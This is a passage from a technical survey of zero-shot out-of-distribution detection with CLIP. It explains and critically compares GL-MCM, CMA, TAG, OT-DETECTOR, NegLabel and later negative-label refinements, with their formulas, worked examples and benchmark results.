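| MS-COCO | 73.96% | 62.21% | 85.55% | 87.94% |
| Pascal-VOC | 38.88% | 31.12% | 92.86% | 93.81% |

The gain on ImageNet-1k is mostly in FPR95. This would be consistent with the method raising the scores of a minority of low-scoring ID images, since such images affect FPR95 much more than AUROC.

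Patches can't replace the whole image, as the patch score alone has an AUROC of only 73.73% on ImageNet-1k. A large object covers many patches, and none of them may show enough of it to be recognisable. In one pair of examples, MCM wrongly rejected a photograph with a small cradle, while the patch score wrongly rejected one in which a jacamar, a tropical bird, filled much of the frame. The combined score accepted both. *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* also points out that a prompt such as "a photo of a [category]" describes a whole picture, so its embedding is an imperfect match for a patch.

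The softmax also matters for patch scores. When Miyai and colleagues replaced both parts of the score with raw maximum cosines, the FPR95 on ImageNet-1k rose to 53.1%. Using CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01 in the patch score instead raised it to 50.72%.

GL-MCM is weakest on Textures. With ImageNet-1k as ID, its AUROC there drops slightly, from 86.11% to 85.54%, and with MS-COCO as ID, its FPR95 rises from 65.10% to 72.08%. Perhaps a close-up of a surface looks much like a patch of some familiar object. But this can't fully explain the results, because with a ResNet-50 image encoder GL-MCM improves on Textures and does slightly worse on iNaturalist. The datasets on which GL-MCM does poorly are therefore likely to change with the encoder.

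### Neutral phrases as a reference

Concept Matching with Agent (CMA) deals with a different weakness of MCM, which compares the class names only with each other. An image that fits one name slightly and the rest not at all can score as high as a clear match. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add M neutral phrases, which they call agents, to the comparison. One example is "a large photo of the scene we live in". If $a_m$ is the image's similarity to phrase *m*, the score is

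$$S_{\text{CMA}} = \frac{e^{s_{\max}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{a_m/\tau}}$$

The maximum in the numerator is taken over class names only. The phrases appear in the denominator, so an image that matches them well gets a lower score. The idea came from examples in which a picture of a cat best matched the word "cat", while pictures of things not on the class list best matched a long sentence that named no object.

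With τ = 1 and as many phrases as class names, which is the usual setting, the approximation used for MCM gives

$$S_{\text{CMA}} \approx \frac{1}{2K}\left(1+s_{\max}-\frac{\bar{s}+\bar{a}}{2}\right)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the mean similarity to the neutral phrases. An offset shared by all texts still cancels. But if only the similarities to the class names rise, the bracket grows by half the rise. CMA thus removes an image's general closeness to text while keeping part of the evidence that it fits the list as a whole.

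Suppose a second image's similarities to the four names are all 0.10 lower than image A's, and both images have a similarity of 0.20 to each of four neutral phrases. MCM gives both images a score of 0.273. CMA correctly scores image A higher, at 0.137 compared with 0.130 for the second image.

On ImageNet-1k, Lee and colleagues report an FPR95 of 32.79% and an AUROC of 93.05% for CMA, against 42.82% and 90.76% for MCM. The biggest improvement is on Places, where the FPR95 falls from 44.76% to 29.86%. Some of the gain may come from the change in prompts, because CMA also drops the prompt template and embeds the bare class names.

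The choice of phrase is a serious difficulty. The average FPR95 differs by 19.95 points between the best and worst phrases tested, about twice CMA's advantage over MCM. If the headline result used the best phrase, the worst would have an FPR95 of about 53%, which is worse than MCM's. The sentence about "the scene we live in" performs poorly on average, but better on SUN than on the other collections. Lee and colleagues present this as a chance to tailor phrases to the setting, but a user who doesn't know what OOD images to expect has no basis for choosing one.

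### Averaging over shuffled prompts

TAG (text prompt augmentation) also addresses sensitivity to wording, but it needs no new phrases. Liu and Zach shuffle the words of "a photo of a [class name]", keeping the class name intact, to make M versions of the prompt. They compute a full score $S_m$ with each version and average the results:

$$S_{\text{TAG}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S_m$$

Each $S_m$ can be the maximum similarity, the energy or a softmax score. Computing these separate scores differs from prompt ensembling, which averages the text embeddings and then computes one score.

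Scrambling a prompt's grammar does surprisingly little harm. For one photograph of a china cabinet, CLIP gave the correct class a probability of 79.39% with the normal prompt and 87.99% with "china cabinet of a a photo". Averaging over prompts presumably helps because the effects of particular wordings partly cancel out, while a true match remains under every wording.

With CIFAR-100 as ID, ViT-L/14 and ten shuffles, the softmax scores benefit most. MCM's FPR95 falls from 79.36% to 68.30%, and its AUROC rises by 2.70 points. The raw maximum's AUROC rises by only 0.39 points. Liu and Zach list a fall of 8.54 points in its FPR95, but this is calculated from an average of 70.85% for the unmodified score. The five results they averaged actually have a mean of 63.1%, so the improvement is about 0.8 points.

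With TAG, the energy score's AUROC falls slightly, from 79.99% to 78.79%. It drops about nine points on each of two scene-image datasets, iSUN (from 86.01% to 77.06%) and LSUN (from 59.72% to 50.48%), which outweighs its gains on Places and Textures. TAG's gains are smaller on ImageNet-1k than on CIFAR-100. Its ImageNet-1k results aren't comparable with those of GL-MCM and CMA because two of the four OOD datasets are different.

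### Optimal transport over a batch of images

OT-DETECTOR scores a batch of images together. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *OT-DETECTOR*, use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move mass from one set of points to another. Each of the *n* images in the batch supplies a mass of 1/*n*, and each of the K class names must receive 1/K. Moving mass from image *i* to name *j* costs $c_{ij}=1-s_{ij}$. The method finds the amounts $P_{ij}$ that minimise

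$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}c_{ij} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

The second term spreads the mass more evenly, and ε is 90. Because each image's total is fixed at 1/*n*, the solution has the form

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{b_j\,e^{\varepsilon s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\,e^{\varepsilon s_{ik}}}$$

This is a softmax with a temperature of 1/90 (about 0.011) and a weight $b_j$ for each name. The weights give every name the same total, so a name that matches too many images gets a smaller weight.

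The final score combines two quantities:

$$S_{\text{OT}} = \alpha\max_j P_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\left(1-\sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}c_{ij}\right)$$

The first score is the largest share that any name receives from the image. Substituting $c_{ij}=1-s_{ij}$ makes the second a constant plus $\sum_j P_{ij}s_{ij}$, an average of the image's similarities that gives more weight to its best matches. OT-DETECTOR therefore combines a softmax score, which cancels the offset, with a similarity score that keeps it.

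Before scoring, the method also refines each image's embedding, to deal with OOD images that share parts or backgrounds with an ID class. The steps are:

1. Take 256 random crops and classify each one.
2. Keep the crops that get the same label as the whole image.
3. Of these, choose the 20 with the largest gap between the best and second-best match.
4. Average their embeddings, giving more weight to crops with larger gaps.

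The chosen crops tend to show the object when the image is ID. If CLIP mistakes an unfamiliar bird for a jay, the crops may show only a jay-like tail, which moves the embedding away from that of a real jay.

Liu and colleagues report the effect of each part on ImageNet-1k:

| Score | FPR95, whole image | FPR95, refined by crops |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.74% | 38.67% |
| Largest share only | 31.30% | 27.88% |
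| Weighted similarity only | 43.76% | 29.25% |
| Both | 29.54% | 23.65% |

The full method has an AUROC of 94.49%. It also does well on near-OOD images. With ImageNet-100 as ID and ImageNet-10 as OOD, its FPR95 is 22.60%, or 32.65% without the crops, compared with 66.37% for MCM. With the two sets swapped, MCM is slightly better (2.29% against 3.06%).

The headline figure somewhat overstates performance, because Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each OOD collection, from 0 for Places to 0.6 for Textures. A user can't do this without knowing which OOD images will arrive. The gain from this tuning is small, however, since their results with α fixed at 0.5 average to an FPR95 of 25.08%. The crops are a larger practical drawback, because the image encoder has to process hundreds of views of each picture.

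The need for a batch is harder to avoid. With a single image, the rule that each name receives a total of 1/K fixes every $P_{1j}$ at 1/K. The largest share is then the same for all images, and the weighted similarity becomes the plain mean, which is the high-temperature limit of energy. Even in a large batch, an image's score depends on the other images. The equal totals also assume that the classes are about equally common, as they are in ImageNet-1k's test images, but a user's photographs may be mostly of a few classes.

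## Comparing images with thousands of unrelated words

NegLabel scores an image by comparing how well it matches the class names with how well it matches about 10,000 unrelated words, called negative labels. Matching the negative labels counts as evidence that the image is outside the ID classes. CMA's neutral phrases serve a similar purpose, but its error rate depends heavily on which phrase the user picks. With thousands of words, no single choice matters much, and some of the words will probably describe any unfamiliar image. If the ID classes are pet breeds, for example, a photo of a tractor should match "tractor" or "harvester" better than any breed.

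Jiang, Liu and colleagues introduced NegLabel in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024). On ImageNet-1k with CLIP ViT-B/16, they report an AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40%, compared with 90.82% and 43.93% for MCM. NegLabel requires no training beyond CLIP's and uses no in-distribution images.

### Choosing the negative labels

The words come from WordNet. Jiang and colleagues use only its nouns and adjectives, about 70,000 in all, because most other words either have a related noun or adjective or don't name anything specific. The selection has four steps:

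1. Write every word and every class name into the prompt "The nice [label]." and embed the prompts with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Compute the cosine between the word and each of the K class names. The negative of each cosine is a distance.
3. Sort the word's K distances from smallest to largest and take the 5th percentile as its distance from the whole list.
4. Keep the 10,000 words with the largest distances.

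If $t_w$ is the embedding of word *w* and $t_k$ that of class name *k*, the distance in step 3 is

$$d(w) = \operatorname{percentile}_{5}\{-\cos(t_w,t_1),\dots,-\cos(t_w,t_K)\}$$

With 1,000 class names, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name. Using a percentile instead of the smallest distance prevents one odd class name from ruling out every word near it, but a word can then be very close to a few class names and still pass. The choice of percentile made little difference in the experiments. FPR95 was 26.81% with the smallest distance, 25.40% with the 5th percentile and 25.63% with the median, and it reached 28.08% only at the 95th percentile.

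The selection compares texts with texts because a zero-shot detector has no ID images. It therefore assumes that a word far from the class names is also a poor match for photographs of those classes. CLIP's training makes this likely because it gives matching images and texts similar embeddings, but Peng and colleagues point out that cosine similarity is not guaranteed to reflect meaning. The list of selected words contains errors, including subtypes of ID classes and proper nouns, which *NegRefine* (2025) tries to remove. The selection runs once for each list of classes and takes a few minutes on one graphics card.

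### The score

Let $s_1,\dots,s_K$ be an image's similarities to the class names and $n_1,\dots,n_M$ its similarities to the M negative labels. The score is the class names' share of a softmax over both lists:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{n_m/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is 0.01, CLIP's own value. Two invented images, with two class names and three negative labels, show how the score behaves:

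| | Similarities to class names | Similarities to negative labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 0.9999 |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.24, 0.22 | 0.27, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.053 |

For the familiar image, the best class name scores 0.10 higher than the best negative label, which at this temperature makes its term about 22,000 times as large ($e^{10}$). For the unfamiliar image, a negative label scores 0.03 higher than the best class name, which makes its term about 20 times as large.

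The formula is closely related to the energy score. Let $E_{\text{ID}}=\tau\log\sum_{k} e^{s_k/\tau}$ be the energy score over the class names, which is higher for better matches, and let $E_{\text{neg}}=\tau\log\sum_{m} e^{n_m/\tau}$ be the same quantity over the negative labels. Then

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(E_{\text{neg}}-E_{\text{ID}})/\tau}}$$

NegLabel thus ranks images by the first energy minus the second. As in MCM, the subtraction cancels any constant added to an image's similarity to every text.

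Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of combining the similarities on ImageNet-1k:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to a class name, without negative labels | 86.87% | 61.25% |
| Mean similarity to class names minus mean similarity to negative labels | 81.27% | 65.51% |
| Highest similarity to a class name divided by the sum of all similarities | 92.98% | 30.87% |
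| NegLabel's formula with only the best class name in the numerator | 93.46% | 27.48% |
| NegLabel's formula | 93.76% | 28.19% |

The difference between the means is what NegLabel's formula reduces to at very high temperatures, so its poor result explains why the method needs a low τ. Most of the 10,000 words have nothing to do with any given image. Averaging over them all hides the few that fit, whereas a low temperature gives those few nearly all the weight. (The paper also includes a sweep over temperatures, but its results are erratic above 0.02, where AUROC falls to 84.83%, returns to 94.22% and falls again.)

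The third score in the table does surprisingly well. It has no exponential, so no single negative label can influence it much, and only the labels' total similarity to the image matters. Much of the benefit of negative labels may therefore come from a steadier baseline for judging the best match. MCM has to use the average over the class names as its baseline, which changes with how well the image fits those names overall.

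### Averaging over groups

The results in that table leave out NegLabel's last step. This step splits the 10,000 words into 100 groups of 100, computes a score using each group with all the class names, and averages the 100 scores.

Grouping reduces how much an ID image's score drops when the image happens to match an unrelated word. Suppose an ID image has a similarity of 0.28 to its true class and 0.15 to every negative label except one, which it matches at 0.30. The similarities to the other class names are too low to affect the score. With all 10,000 words in one softmax, the image scores only 0.12. With 100 groups, the unrelated word affects only one group. The other 99 give scores close to 1, so the average is 0.99.

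An OOD image that matched only one negative label would benefit just as much, so grouping works only if OOD images usually match several words in different groups. The results suggest that they do, since grouping raises AUROC from 93.76% to 94.21% and lowers FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. The number of groups hardly matters, as AUROC stays between 94.16% and 94.23% from 50 to 1,000 groups. But grouping doesn't help when the words are chosen randomly, and FPR95 is about 34.7% with or without it.

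The added words require little extra computation. Comparing an image with 10,000 stored text embeddings takes about a millisecond, and the image still goes through the encoder only once.

### Why more words should help

Jiang and colleagues support the method with a simplified model in which an image matches a negative label if their similarity exceeds a fixed cut-off. An ID image matches each negative label with probability $p_1$, and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$. If the matches are independent, the number of matches among $M$ negative labels has a binomial distribution with mean $Mp$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$. The detector rejects images with too many matches.

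Adding words separates the two kinds of image because the distance between the means grows in proportion to M, while the standard deviations grow only with its square root. When M is large enough for a normal approximation, the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is

$$\text{FPR95} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

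where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and 1.645 is its 95th percentile.

For example, suppose ID images match 1% of the words and OOD images match 2%. With 1,000 words, ID images have 10 matches on average and OOD images have 20. The threshold is about 15 matches, and roughly 14% of OOD images fall below it. That share falls to about 2% with 2,000 words and to practically zero with 10,000. The gap between the match rates matters as much as the number of words. If ID images matched 1.5% of the words instead of 1%, the FPR95 with 1,000 words would rise from roughly 14% to about 62%. The selection step is meant to keep this gap wide by discarding words that ID images are likely to match.

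The measured FPR95 with 10,000 words is 25.40%, far higher than the model predicts. One reason is that the matches aren't independent. An image that matches "smartphone" will also match "cellphone" and "mobile phone", so the extra words add almost no information. If the 10,000 words were 1,000 sets of ten perfect synonyms, the FPR95 in the example would go back up to 14%. The words also aren't equally useful, since many match hardly any images. The paper acknowledges both limits and says adding words can't improve detection indefinitely.

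The same paper tests the simplified model more directly by ranking images only on the number of negative labels they match at a cosine similarity of 0.25 or more. This count has an average AUROC of 78.12%, with 98.97% on iNaturalist and 62.04% on Places. The assumption that OOD images match clearly more negative labels than ID images therefore holds for the plants in iNaturalist but barely holds for the scenes in Places.

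Another problem is that the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$ shrinks as the list grows. In *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) object that the model treats this gap as constant, although it exists only because the method starts with the words farthest from the class names. Each later word is closer to those names and more likely to match an ID image. Once the list includes the whole dictionary, they argue, ID and OOD images match the words about equally often.

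In their simplest version of the corrected model, the gap falls in a straight line to zero as the share *r* of the dictionary in use goes from 0 to 1. The separation between ID and OOD images is then proportional to $\sqrt{r}\,(1-r)$. The first factor is the benefit of having more words, and the second is the shrinking gap. The product is largest at *r* = 1/3. When Chen and colleagues varied the share for NegLabel, they found the expected pattern but with an earlier optimum:

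| Share of WordNet used | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 32.89% | 27.98% | 25.99% | 25.55% | 25.74% | 27.01% | 29.09% | 33.91% |

NegLabel still does better than MCM even with the whole dictionary. The corrected model would predict no separation at that point, but it includes only matches with negative labels, while NegLabel's score also uses similarities to the class names.

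### Distant words and random words

To find out how much the selection contributes, Jiang and colleagues compared the farthest words with words drawn at random from WordNet. The random results are averages over ten draws:

| Number of words | Farthest: AUROC | Farthest: FPR95 | Random: AUROC | Random: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.16% | 99.24% | 90.27% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 89.61% | 46.20% | 90.80% | 40.97% |
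| 1,000 | 91.60% | 36.14% | 91.67% | 35.69% |
| 2,000 | 93.01% | 30.42% | 91.84% | 34.99% |
| 10,000 | 94.21% | 25.40% | 92.01% | 34.69% |
| 50,000 | 92.70% | 31.67% | 92.16% | 34.03% |

With few words, choosing them at random works better than choosing the farthest ones. The paper's explanation is that the farthest words are remote from OOD images as well as ID images, so neither kind matches them. This fits the near-chance result for the 100 farthest words. Their AUROC is also almost identical on all four OOD collections, between 53.04% and 53.34%, which would be unlikely if the words distinguished the images by content. Perhaps nearly all the scores were so close to 1 that rounding made them equal.

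With random words, AUROC stops improving at about 92% once there are 5,000 words. MCM has an FPR95 of 43.93%. Using 10,000 random words lowers this by about 9 points, and selecting the words lowers it by about another 9, so the two parts of the method contribute about equally.

Most of the 10,000 selected words are redundant. In another experiment, the researchers kept the 100 groups of 100 words but averaged the scores of only some of the groups. Averaging ten randomly chosen groups, which contain 1,000 words in total, gave an AUROC of 93.69%, and averaging fifty gave 94.15%. The 1,000 farthest words gave only 91.60%, probably because they cover a narrower range of subjects.

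AUROC is at least 93.85% with anywhere between 5,000 and 20,000 words. The choice of prompt matters more. Replacing "The nice [label]." with "A photo of a [label]." lowers AUROC to 91.34% and raises FPR95 to 36.78%, which loses more than half of the improvement over MCM. The label alone does better, with an AUROC of 93.65% and an FPR95 of 28.34%, while "A dark photo of a [label]." lowers AUROC to 86.50%.

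Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences to the positive or negative tone of the adjectives. Tone can't be the main factor, though, because a label with no adjective does better than "A good photo of a [label]." (92.33%). Dropping the words "photo of" seems to help more. The prompt comparison used the same benchmark as the main result, so that result probably slightly overstates the method's performance.

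### Which dictionary

The source of the words matters more than most of the settings. Jiang and colleagues tried article titles from Wikipedia and a large English word list, in each case drawing 70,000 entries at random and keeping the 10,000 farthest. Chen and colleagues later tested a list of the 20,000 most common English words, of which 17,000 are nouns or adjectives. The AUROC values, with ImageNet-1k as ID, are:

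| Source of words | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 99.49% | 95.49% | 91.64% | 90.22% | 94.21% |
| Large English word list | 99.23% | 94.20% | 90.17% | 87.77% | 92.84% |
| Common English words | 86.91% | 95.03% | 91.52% | 83.69% | 89.29% |
| French Wikipedia titles | 91.99% | 90.62% | 90.37% | 80.86% | 88.46% |
| English Wikipedia titles | 96.07% | 93.08% | 90.09% | 73.38% | 88.16% |

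The average for common words comes from Peng and colleagues. Chen and colleagues list the same four values but report a higher average, apparently by mistake.

When the negative labels are common words or either set of Wikipedia titles, the average AUROC is below MCM's 90.82%, so the user would do better with no negative labels. This doesn't fit well with the conclusion Jiang and colleagues draw from their part of these results, that negative labels are robust to the choice of source. Wikipedia titles are often the names of people, places and creative works, and CLIP may not connect many of these with anything visible. English titles do especially badly on Textures, where a detector needs words for surfaces and patterns.

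A bigger dictionary doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues found that NegLabel's average AUROC fell from 94.21% with 70,000 WordNet words to 93.53% with 121,000 words from a newer WordNet, and to 92.71% with all 319,000 nouns and adjectives from the large English list. They attribute the decline to synonyms, which add little information, and rare words, which few images match. The best vocabulary evidently depends on the test images, so some later detectors replace words during testing.

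### Do plant names explain the iNaturalist result?

NegLabel scores 99.49% on iNaturalist, far better than on the other collections. The benchmark's iNaturalist images show 110 kinds of plants, and WordNet contains thousands of plant names, including many scientific ones. NegLabel's negative labels may therefore include the names of the OOD classes or their close relatives.

The paper's appendix doesn't test this. It explains the result by the difference in subject: many ImageNet-1k classes are animals or foods, while iNaturalist shows plants, and scene photographs often contain extra objects that cause confusion. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plants are just as different from ImageNet-1k when the negative labels are common words, yet AUROC then falls to 86.91% and FPR95 rises from 1.91% to 65.43%. MCM, which uses no negative labels, has an AUROC of 94.59% on the same images.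 On SUN and Places, the change to common words makes almost no difference. Most of the benefit on plants must therefore come from the less common words in WordNet.

In another appendix experiment that supports this, the researchers gave a detector the true names of all the OOD classes, which a real user wouldn't have. This raised AUROC from 95.49% to 98.37% on SUN and from 90.22% to 95.30% on Textures, but only from 99.49% to 99.57% on iNaturalist. iNaturalist left little room for improvement, but WordNet's words were almost as good as the true names there. Liu and colleagues also observe that the negative labels describe iNaturalist so well that they can even identify an image's true label.

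The exact names of the 110 iNaturalist plants probably aren't necessary for most of the effect. A hundred random WordNet words give an AUROC of 96.06% on iNaturalist. Even if all 110 names appeared once each among the 70,000 words, a sample of 100 would contain only 0.16 of them on average. More general plant words, or the names of similar plants, seem to be enough to beat MCM. Exact names may account for the remaining improvement to 99.49%. Removing the 110 names from WordNet, and then all plant names, would show how much each contributes.

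Jiang and colleagues accept that the word list may include the names of OOD classes. They consider this fair if the list is large enough, and compare it to testing CLIP on tasks that its training data may have covered. They also say that developers who know which OOD classes to expect can add those names to the list. The argument is reasonable for general-purpose use, since real unfamiliar objects often have dictionary names, but the iNaturalist result is still a poor guide to how well NegLabel will work on objects that WordNet doesn't name.

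### Narrow lists and similar classes

NegLabel makes almost no errors on narrow lists of ID classes, where MCM already made few. Its FPR95 is 0.07% for Oxford-Pet and 0.13% for CUB-200, against 1.70% and 7.09% for MCM. With ImageNet-100 as ID, NegLabel's FPR95 is 12.84%, against 32.58% for MCM. The method also works with other vision-language models, though not always as well. With Google's ALIGN, its AUROC on ImageNet-1k is 90.76%.

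The benefit is less certain for near-OOD images. Chen and colleagues reran NegLabel with its released settings and mostly found smaller gains than the original paper:

| ID classes | OOD classes | MCM: FPR95 | NegLabel, original | NegLabel, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 6.00% | 5.10% | 5.00% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 13.04% | 4.60% | 11.60% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 60.00% | 40.20% | 49.40% |

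Smaller gains on near-OOD images are to be expected, because the method tends to discard the words that would be most useful for detecting them. If "horse" is an ID class, for example, "zebra" is probably too close to it to be among the 10,000 farthest words, so a photograph of a zebra has to match some other negative label to be detected.

### Images in unfamiliar styles

An ID image, such as a pencil sketch of a beagle, can be hard to recognise because of its style. Jiang and colleagues tested this with four alternative sets of ID images for ImageNet classes, keeping the usual OOD collections. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of ordinary test photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains art, toys, tattoos and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, misclassifies.

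| ID images | MCM: AUROC | NegLabel: AUROC | MCM: FPR95 | NegLabel: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 90.82% | 94.21% | 43.93% | 25.40% |
| ImageNetV2 | 87.43% | 93.08% | 55.61% | 29.77% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 82.26% | 93.59% | 70.13% | 27.42% |
| ImageNet-R | 76.68% | 94.54% | 76.72% | 20.63% |
| ImageNet-A | 72.16% | 87.94% | 80.88% | 43.23% |

MCM performs much worse on all four sets, whereas NegLabel performs badly only on ImageNet-A. NegLabel does slightly better on ImageNet-R than on the original photographs, though the rows aren't strictly comparable because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 of the classes.

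The researchers' explanation is that MCM gives a high score only when one class name stands out, while NegLabel adds up the evidence for all of them. Suppose a sketch of a husky has similarities of 0.25 to both "husky" and "malamute", 0.18 to two other class names and 0.19 to each of three negative labels. Because the two breeds tie, the best match is only 0.035 above the average over the class names, which gives a low MCM score. NegLabel's score is 0.996, because both breeds count in its numerator. It would be 0.50 if only the best class name counted there. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP labels a photograph of a husky in a shark costume as a great white shark. This is also an ImageNet-1k class, so the image still counts as ID.

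The sum is probably only part of the reason for NegLabel's robustness. On ordinary ImageNet-1k images, using the sum instead of the best class name raises AUROC by 0.3 points and makes FPR95 slightly worse. The paper doesn't include that comparison for the sketches or the other altered images, where confusion between classes is more common and the sum should help more. The negative labels may also help, since a poor sketch of a dog can still match "dog" better than any of 10,000 unrelated words.

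## Correcting and extending the list of negative labels

NegLabel chooses its negative labels once for each list of classes, by comparing words with class names. Some of the chosen words describe ID images, and some OOD images match none of the words well. Most later methods keep NegLabel's score, or a similar one, and change its inputs.

### Subtypes, proper nouns and double matches

A word can be far from most class names and still describe one of the classes. NegLabel's distance for a word is roughly its distance to the 50th-closest of 1,000 class names, so "african daisy" can enter the list of negative labels even though "daisy" is an ImageNet-1k class. CLIP also tends to give specific labels higher similarities than general ones. In an example from *NegRefine*, a photograph of a daisy has a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.342 to "african daisy", and the detector rejects it. Proper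 nouns cause similar errors. A photograph of a beach has a similarity of 0.275 to "beach" and 0.315 to "costa rica", although the beach is not in Costa Rica.

The remedy is to ask a language model whether each negative label is a proper noun or a subcategory of any of the ten class names closest to it, and to remove the label if either is true. Removing the proper noun "tobago" should do little harm, because "island" can still match an image of an unfamiliar island. WordNet's own hierarchy would not identify "african daisy" as a subcategory of "daisy", because it puts both on the same level. The filter removes 1,749 proper nouns, about a fifth of the list, and 307 subcategories.

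Other ID images match a negative label for good reason. A photograph of a bee on a flower has a similarity of 0.302 to "bee" and 0.319 to "tickseed sunflower", and both labels are right. Filtering can't help here, so *NegRefine* also changes the score. It joins the two labels into "bee and tickseed sunflower", which matches the photograph at 0.344. If the class name truly applies, adding it to the negative label should raise the similarity. Let $c_{ij}$ be the image's similarity to the text "name *i* and label *j*", for the five best-matching class names and the five best-matching negative labels. The extra score is

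$$S_{\text{match}} = \max_{i,j}\frac{e^{c_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{c_{ij}/\tau}+e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

and the final score is $S_{\text{NegLabel}}+2S_{\text{match}}$. The pair in the bee example gives 0.92.

A longer text can match an image better even when the class name doesn't apply. In the paper's OOD example, joining the labels raises the similarity by 0.0158, which still gives an extra score of 0.83. The detector rejects that image only because the threshold on the final score is high, at 2.85 out of 3. The method also takes more computation than NegLabel, since each image can require 25 new text embeddings.

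Both changes help. The experiments start from a list that Chen and colleagues had already extended with phrases, and use OOD collections with few or no stray ImageNet-1k objects:

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Extended list, NegLabel's score | 89.97% | 34.47% |
| With the filter | 90.95% | 31.88% |
| With the extra score | 91.35% | 31.70% |
| With both | 91.79% | 30.12% |

Although there are few subcategories, they matter more than the proper nouns. With the extra score, deleting only the subcategories lowers FPR95 by 0.88 points, compared with 0.61 for deleting only the proper nouns. The choice of language model makes almost no difference.

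### Choosing words by their distance from images

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* that CLIP's training loss compares images with texts but never texts with each other. A word that NegLabel selects for its distance from the class names may therefore still match an ID image better than the correct name does. In one of their examples, an image of a triceratops matches "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than "triceratops".

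Their selection rule uses images instead. For each class *k*, they average the embeddings of 16 training photographs to get $\bar{x}_k$. A word *w* remains a candidate only if, for every class, it matches this average less well than the class name does:

$$\cos(t_w,\bar{x}_k) < \cos(t_k,\bar{x}_k)\quad\text{for all } k$$

They then keep the 2,000 candidates with the largest total margin,

$$D(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[\cos(t_k,\bar{x}_k)-\cos(t_w,\bar{x}_k)\bigr]$$

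The first cosine in the sum is the same for every word, so the ranking simply favours words with low average similarity to ID images. That could be a weakness, because a word that matches no photographs would rank highly but be useless as a negative label.

The new selection rule adds little by itself. On ImageNet-1k, it raises AUROC from 94.21% to 94.56% and lowers FPR95 from 25.40% to 24.12%. The full method reaches 97.43% AUROC and 14.04% FPR95, but most of that improvement comes from adapting to test images as they arrive. Either mismatched distances aren't NegLabel's main problem, or the rule doesn't correct them well.

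For ImageNet-1k, the rule also needs 16,000 labelled photographs, which a user with only class names doesn't have. Xu and colleagues call the method zero-shot because they train nothing on these photographs, but the definition that Miyai and colleagues use would exclude it.

### Subtracting the words that aren't negative

Peng and colleagues accept that any word list will contain some labels related to the ID classes, and try to correct the score for them. Suppose a share π of the list consists of related labels and the rest are true negatives. Take *m* words from the list, with similarities $u_1,\dots,u_m$ to the image, and define

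$$A=\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k/\tau},\qquad B=\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{u_i/\tau}$$

The average exponential over the list is then a mixture of two averages, R for related labels and N for true negatives:

$$\frac{B}{m}\approx \pi R+(1-\pi)N$$

Only N belongs in the score, and solving for it gives $N\approx(B/m-\pi R)/(1-\pi)$. NegLabel's score is A/(A + B). Replacing B with *m*N gives the debiased score:

$$S_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{A}{A+\dfrac{B-\pi mR}{1-\pi}}$$

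R is still unknown, because nobody has marked which words are related. To estimate it, Peng and colleagues make artificial related labels by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each coordinate of every class name's embedding and rescaling the result to length one. They then average the exponentials of the image's similarities to these vectors. They set π to 0.5. Unlike NegLabel, they use the 12,000 words in the densest regions of the text space, regardless of the ID classes. As in NegLabel, they split the words into 100 groups and average the scores.

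On ImageNet-1k the method has an AUROC of 94.52% and an FPR95 of 22.37%, compared with 94.21% and 25.40% for NegLabel. The subtraction probably contributes little to this improvement, because the noise is far too small to imitate related labels. The noise typically changes an image's similarity to a class name by about 0.001, while going from "daisy" to "african daisy" in the daisy example changed it by 0.023.

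If the artificial labels are nearly copies of the class names, R is close to A/K. With 120 words per group and 1,000 classes, the score becomes

$$S_{\text{debiased}}\approx\frac{1}{0.88+2B/A}$$

NegLabel's score is 1/(1 + B/A). This score and Peng and colleagues' score both fall as B/A rises, so within one group of words they rank images in the same order. Averaging over groups can change the order somewhat, but only as it would if NegLabel counted each negative label about 2.3 times. The new choice of words is therefore a more likely source of the gain than the subtraction. Peng and colleagues don't test their score without the subtraction, but they report stable results over a wide range of π, which fits this explanation.

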